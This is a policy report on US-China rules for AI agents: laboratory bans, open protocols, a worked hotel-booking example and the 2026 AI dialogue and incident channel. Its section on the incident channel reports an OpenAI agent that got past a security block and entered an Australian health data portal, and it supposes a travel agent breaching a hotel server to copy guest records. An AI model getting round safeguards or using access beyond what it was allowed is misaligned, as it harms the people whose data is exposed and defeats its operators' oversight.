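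Moving to Singapore may not free an agent company from either government's restrictions. The decision has less effect on companies that only want to connect their agents, because they can do so without one buying the other.

### American laboratories' own bans

Companies impose some of the firmest barriers. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in mainland China or Hong Kong, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there who had found ways to connect. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can't use Claude.

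Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could distill Claude to build competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's willingness to lose that revenue suggests that its concern is sincere, though the ban also keeps a useful tool from competitors.

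Lifting only these bans or only China's approval requirement would change little. A Hangzhou developer could offer Claude to the public only if Anthropic accepted it as a customer and the CAC approved the model.

It is harder to say how the restrictions apply when a permitted customer deals with a forbidden one. In its list of supported countries, OpenAI warns customers against "offering access" elsewhere. A US hotel might be doing that if its booking agent runs on GPT and a traveller in Hangzhou talks to the agent through another one. The natural reading is that the hotel offers rooms, not access to GPT, but that argument gets weaker the more freely its agent will talk about other subjects.

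### The hotel booking under these rules

The table applies the rules to the traveller in Hangzhou who wants a room in Chicago for at most $400.

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese company builds its agent on Claude or GPT | Blocked | The laboratories' bans, and the need for Chinese approval |
| It builds the agent on an approved Chinese model | Allowed | The chip rule may slow later versions |
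| The agent contacts the hotel's agent over A2A | Unclear | China might treat the hotel's agent as an unapproved AI service |
| It sends the guest's name, dates and passport number | Allowed | China's exemption for hotel bookings |
| It sends the guest's travel history for personal offers | Unclear | The booking doesn't require it, so volume and content matter |
| The hotel's agent answers using DeepSeek | Allowed | The DeepSeek order doesn't bind private businesses |
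| The hotel's agent answers using GPT | Unclear | OpenAI's warning about offering access in unsupported countries |
| The guest pays from a Chinese account | Allowed under these rules | The data exemption covers payments; banking rules still apply |

None of the rules clearly forbids the booking itself. The only outright block is on the Chinese company's choice of model, and the company has good alternatives. The steps whose legality is unclear could still stop the booking, because a hotel's lawyers may not think $392 is worth the legal risk.

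Travel in the other direction raises different problems. Suppose an American uses a GPT-based agent to book a room in Hangzhou. OpenAI is serving a customer in the United States, which its terms permit, and the agent isn't offering a service to the Chinese public. US rules on sending Americans' personal data to China concern bulk transfers, and one guest's data is far below the thresholds. The booking should go through today. It might not if China made its identity codes compulsory and applied them to foreign agents that only contact Chinese ones, because OpenAI would then have to register in a country it refuses to serve.

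### What an open protocol can't exempt

Supporters of open protocols sometimes suggest that governments can't block cooperation based on published code, and this is largely true of the code itself. US export rules generally don't apply to technology that anyone can obtain freely, so a Chinese engineer can download A2A, change it and run it without a licence. The US government also couldn't easily withdraw a specification that is already on thousands of computers.

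Huawei's experience shows that open-source code can be of little use without the services that go with it. After the US government restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, the company could still use Android's open-source code. But Google stopped supplying its app store, maps and email for new Huawei phones, and buyers outside China had little interest in a phone without them. A2A's message format is like the Android code, while the hotel's rooms, its authorization server and the payment service are more like Google's apps, because somebody has to keep agreeing to provide them.

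Restrictions can also affect who writes the code. In 2019 American engineers weren't sure whether they could lawfully discuss technical designs with Huawei in standards meetings. Some held back, and in June 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing these discussions. In October 2024 the maintainers of Linux removed about a dozen Russian developers from their list, citing compliance requirements, though the developers could still download the code. The Agentic AI Foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, which is subject to the same American law. Huawei is a member, which export controls allow, but full financial sanctions on a Chinese member would probably end its participation.

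China's standards don't get around these restrictions either. Anyone can read GB/Z 185, but a registration provider can refuse to issue a code. An open protocol lets two systems understand each other, but it doesn't remove any legal or political reason for refusing a connection.

### Security and the cost of separation

The security argument is strongest where a live service gives a foreign government access to something it could use. An official's prompts on DeepSeek's servers are one example, and Beijing could say the same of a Chinese official's prompts on OpenAI's. Connected agents would add to the risk, because an agent can hold passwords, read calendars and act before anyone notices. A government can also reasonably protect its own systems before harm is proven, because if the chairs are right that removal takes years, waiting for proof would mean acting too late.

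The argument is weaker for a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own servers, and even weaker for two agents exchanging dates and a price to book a hotel room. The hotel learns about one guest and the Chinese company learns the price of a room, which is no more than they would learn from a phone call.

Critics such as Chen Jing warn that restrictions raise costs and divide the market. Using an American model adds only about 8 cents a booking in output tokens, but separating the markets would cost more. A hotel chain might need one agent for Chinese guests and another for federal employees, each with its own tests, records and legal advice. A large chain could afford that, but an independent hotel would probably ignore one of the two markets. Bans also give Chinese companies a reason to build substitutes for American technology, and the US would have less influence over how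 those substitutes work.

Much of this burden comes from rules that are broader than the risk. DHS's rule covers every product built on DeepSeek, partly because an agency can't easily tell a copy in Virginia from a service in Hangzhou. Better agent identification would help. The ITU's draft data model, X.aiidm, would record an agent's controller and AI model, and a further field could show where the agent processes data. An agency could then refuse agents that send data to China and accept locally hosted ones. But the same record would make a blanket ban easier to enforce, because governments could recognise Chinese agents.

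## Talks between the two governments

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at all three of their 2026 meetings, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In September their governments agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The published commitments don't cover how agents from the two countries should work together. But investigators using the channel would probably need some of the same identity records that a Chicago hotel would need when an agent from Hangzhou makes a booking.

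### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency, and discussed the technology's risks and global governance, according to CCTV News. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI with care. Neither government had shown any wish to let software launch a missile, so the nuclear promise was easy to make. Compliance is hard to verify because neither government can inspect the other's command systems.

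Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, and Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September led to written texts from both governments. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The American version is in a White House fact sheet, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the Chinese one.

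| Point | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a bilateral channel for SI incidents | Agreement to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents |
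| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, and no agreement on a name |

Apart from the name, the differences are small. The American date allows for an earlier meeting. The word "next" in both texts suggests that the governments already count some exchange as the first, perhaps Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's talks with Chinese officials before the summit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in those talks the US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

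The September commitments are political and not part of a treaty, and either government could drop them. The passages on AI don't name the officials in charge, set an agenda or define what counts as an incident.

### One technology, two names

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including programs that book hotel rooms, whereas researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. Trump objects that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. CCTV News reports that on 29 September he ordered the federal government to use the new term. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order left the legal definition unchanged.

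The claim that both leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence" comes from the White House, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) shows. China's government has not adopted the term. The Foreign Ministry kept "AI" in its list, and in November Xinhua used "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's words. Perhaps Xi simply didn't object when Trump used it.

The difference could lead to missed reports in the incident channel. A Chinese official who took "SI incidents" in the usual sense might think Washington wanted reports only on machines more intelligent than people, and so not report a fairly simple agent that had broken into a hospital's records. The two September texts plainly describe the same channel, which should prevent that mistake, but defining the term in the channel's procedures would still help.

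### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's written account is a Xinhua report, carried in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The best-known American statements about AI at the meeting were spoken. Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. The next day Bessent told CNBC about an understanding on military AI, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

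| Point | Who made it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control | Xi | Written Chinese account |
| They should cooperate more on farm products, energy and super intelligence | Trump | Written Chinese account |
| They will draw up an action plan for their relationship | Both governments | Written Chinese account |
| AI needs some "joint guardrails" | Trump | Spoken |
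| Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, describing what the leaders agreed | Spoken, on television |

Xinhua reports that Xi called for human control, but not that the two leaders agreed on it. The action plan is a joint commitment, but Xinhua doesn't report whether it will include AI.

Trump's guardrails are even less certain. Thorbecke describes them as "joint", while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weaker source, calls them "minimum". Joint guardrails would be rules that both countries follow, while minimum guardrails could be a few basic precautions that each adopts separately. Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). That warning is compatible with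 supporting guardrails if they are few or voluntary.

A guardrail is also different from human control. One example of a guardrail is software that stops an agent from spending more than $400 while its user is asleep. Human control might mean that a person must approve the payment, or only that a person can stop the agent. The published remarks do not make clear which is meant. A booking agent that had to wake its user to approve every payment would be much less useful.

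The military understanding, as Bessent described it, is broader than the Lima one because it covers every military decision that uses AI, not just the use of nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a long list of targets without time to check them is involved in the decision without controlling it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. The leaders were willing to put other matters in writing, since the White House published the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) on the same day.

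According to China's September list, the next exchange of the AI dialogue was due in November. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, so it doesn't show whether that exchange took place. The evidence that the channel exists is second-hand. In early October, CCTV News quoted Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, as saying he understood the channel was already running.

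### How the channel might handle an agent

Neither September text contains a procedure for the channel, so the account below is an inference from those texts and from how agents work.

Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, has compared the idea to the "red phone" between Washington and Moscow. That line opened in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and carried encrypted telegraph messages rather than voice calls. Written messages would also suit AI incidents, because investigators would have to exchange certificate numbers and logs.

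The talks might deal with incidents like one in June 2026, when a security measure blocked an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian medical data. CCTV News reports that the agent found another way in, entered a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed this only during a review in August, and told the Australian authorities by email on 10 September.

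Suppose something similar happened between China and the United States. A Chinese company's travel agent fails to get a room, finds a flaw in the US hotel chain's server and copies the records of 200,000 guests, some of them American officials. The two governments might handle it like this:

1. The hotel's security staff discover the theft and tell a US agency. The Chinese company might also find the fault in its own logs and tell a Chinese regulator.
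2. The US agency decides whether the case is serious enough for the channel.
3. It sends Beijing the time of the theft, the name of the affected system and whatever identifies the agent. It asks China to stop the agent and preserve its logs.
4. Chinese officials find the company, have the agent suspended and report what went wrong.

Washington would most want to know whether the agent had acted by mistake or on orders, since stealing a list of officials looks like espionage. An internet address might lead only to a data centre that thousands of companies use. The name of the AI model wouldn't identify the operator either. An agent built on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, could belong to a company in Ohio, in which case Washington would be wrong to complain to Beijing.

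Investigators would need to know who operated the agent, whom it was acting for and which copy of it was running. The identity codes in the Beijing researchers' draft and the ITU's planned data model would supply much of this information. But an agent that breaks into a server may not present its certificate, and a criminal may have stolen the certificate's key. The operator's own logs would then matter at least as much as any registry.

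The delay in the Australian case points to a more basic problem, which is that a government can't pass on a report it hasn't received. Deadlines for companies to report incidents to their own governments could therefore do more good than a faster line between the two capitals.

The governments also have to decide which incidents to report. The US proposal, which covers national security threats, would sensibly exclude a hotel overcharging a traveller by $50. It might include the stolen guest records because some of the guests were officials. Near misses are harder to classify. CCTV News, citing CNN, describes a US patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship after an intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the report just in time. If the ship had been Chinese, Beijing would have wanted to know, but the US military would have been reluctant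 to disclose the incident. Such a case might also fall under a separate arrangement, because the two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

CCTV, which is Chinese state television, predictably chose American failures, but Chinese agents can presumably fail in the same ways. Each government would have a reason to keep its own incidents quiet, because reporting them would show a rival where its systems are weak. The first reports through the channel will probably concern events that the other side would have discovered anyway.

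### Agent standards and the talks

China is working on agent standards through GB/Z 185 and the CAC's ten points, and the United States through NIST, but the published accounts of their talks don't include the subject. The eight items from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs contain nothing on agents or standards. The White House's September passage on the dialogue covers only risks, benefits and incidents, and Xinhua's report from Shenzhen has nothing on standards.

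At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for countries to align their technical standards for AI more closely and to recognise the UN's important role, according to *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. That would give China another intergovernmental body in which to promote its standards.

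Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejected "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. If China asked to add agent standards to the dialogue, American officials might well see the request as a step toward global governance.

The two governments would have less reason to object to a common form for incident reports, because they could agree on its fields without giving any organisation power over either of them. If the form required an agent's identifier, operator and AI model, Chinese and American officials would have to agree on what those terms mean. Shared definitions would also help a hotel that wants to know who is behind a booking. Nothing published shows that either government has proposed such a form.

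### What analysts expect

Chinese and American analysts who reviewed the May summit differed in tone. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising" and that the summit had helped put the subject on a more pragmatic footing. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, described the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue. The September agreement partly supports Fudan's optimism because it turned a general intention into two named projects. DigiChina's caution still applies to both projects until officials use them regularly.

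Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote *Before the first AI crisis* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, as the Washington summit ended. They argued that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis comes. This aim is modest and probably right. Officials who have dealt with a few minor failures together will know whom to contact about a serious one, and will have some idea whether to believe the answer.

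Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, sees a precedent for cooperation in the Cold War. In remarks that CCTV News broadcast, he said the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country today wants AI to take over. His argument is a good reason to expect China and the United States to cooperate when an agent escapes its operator's control. It is less useful for predicting whether they will accept each other's agent registries, because each has something to gain at the other's expense.
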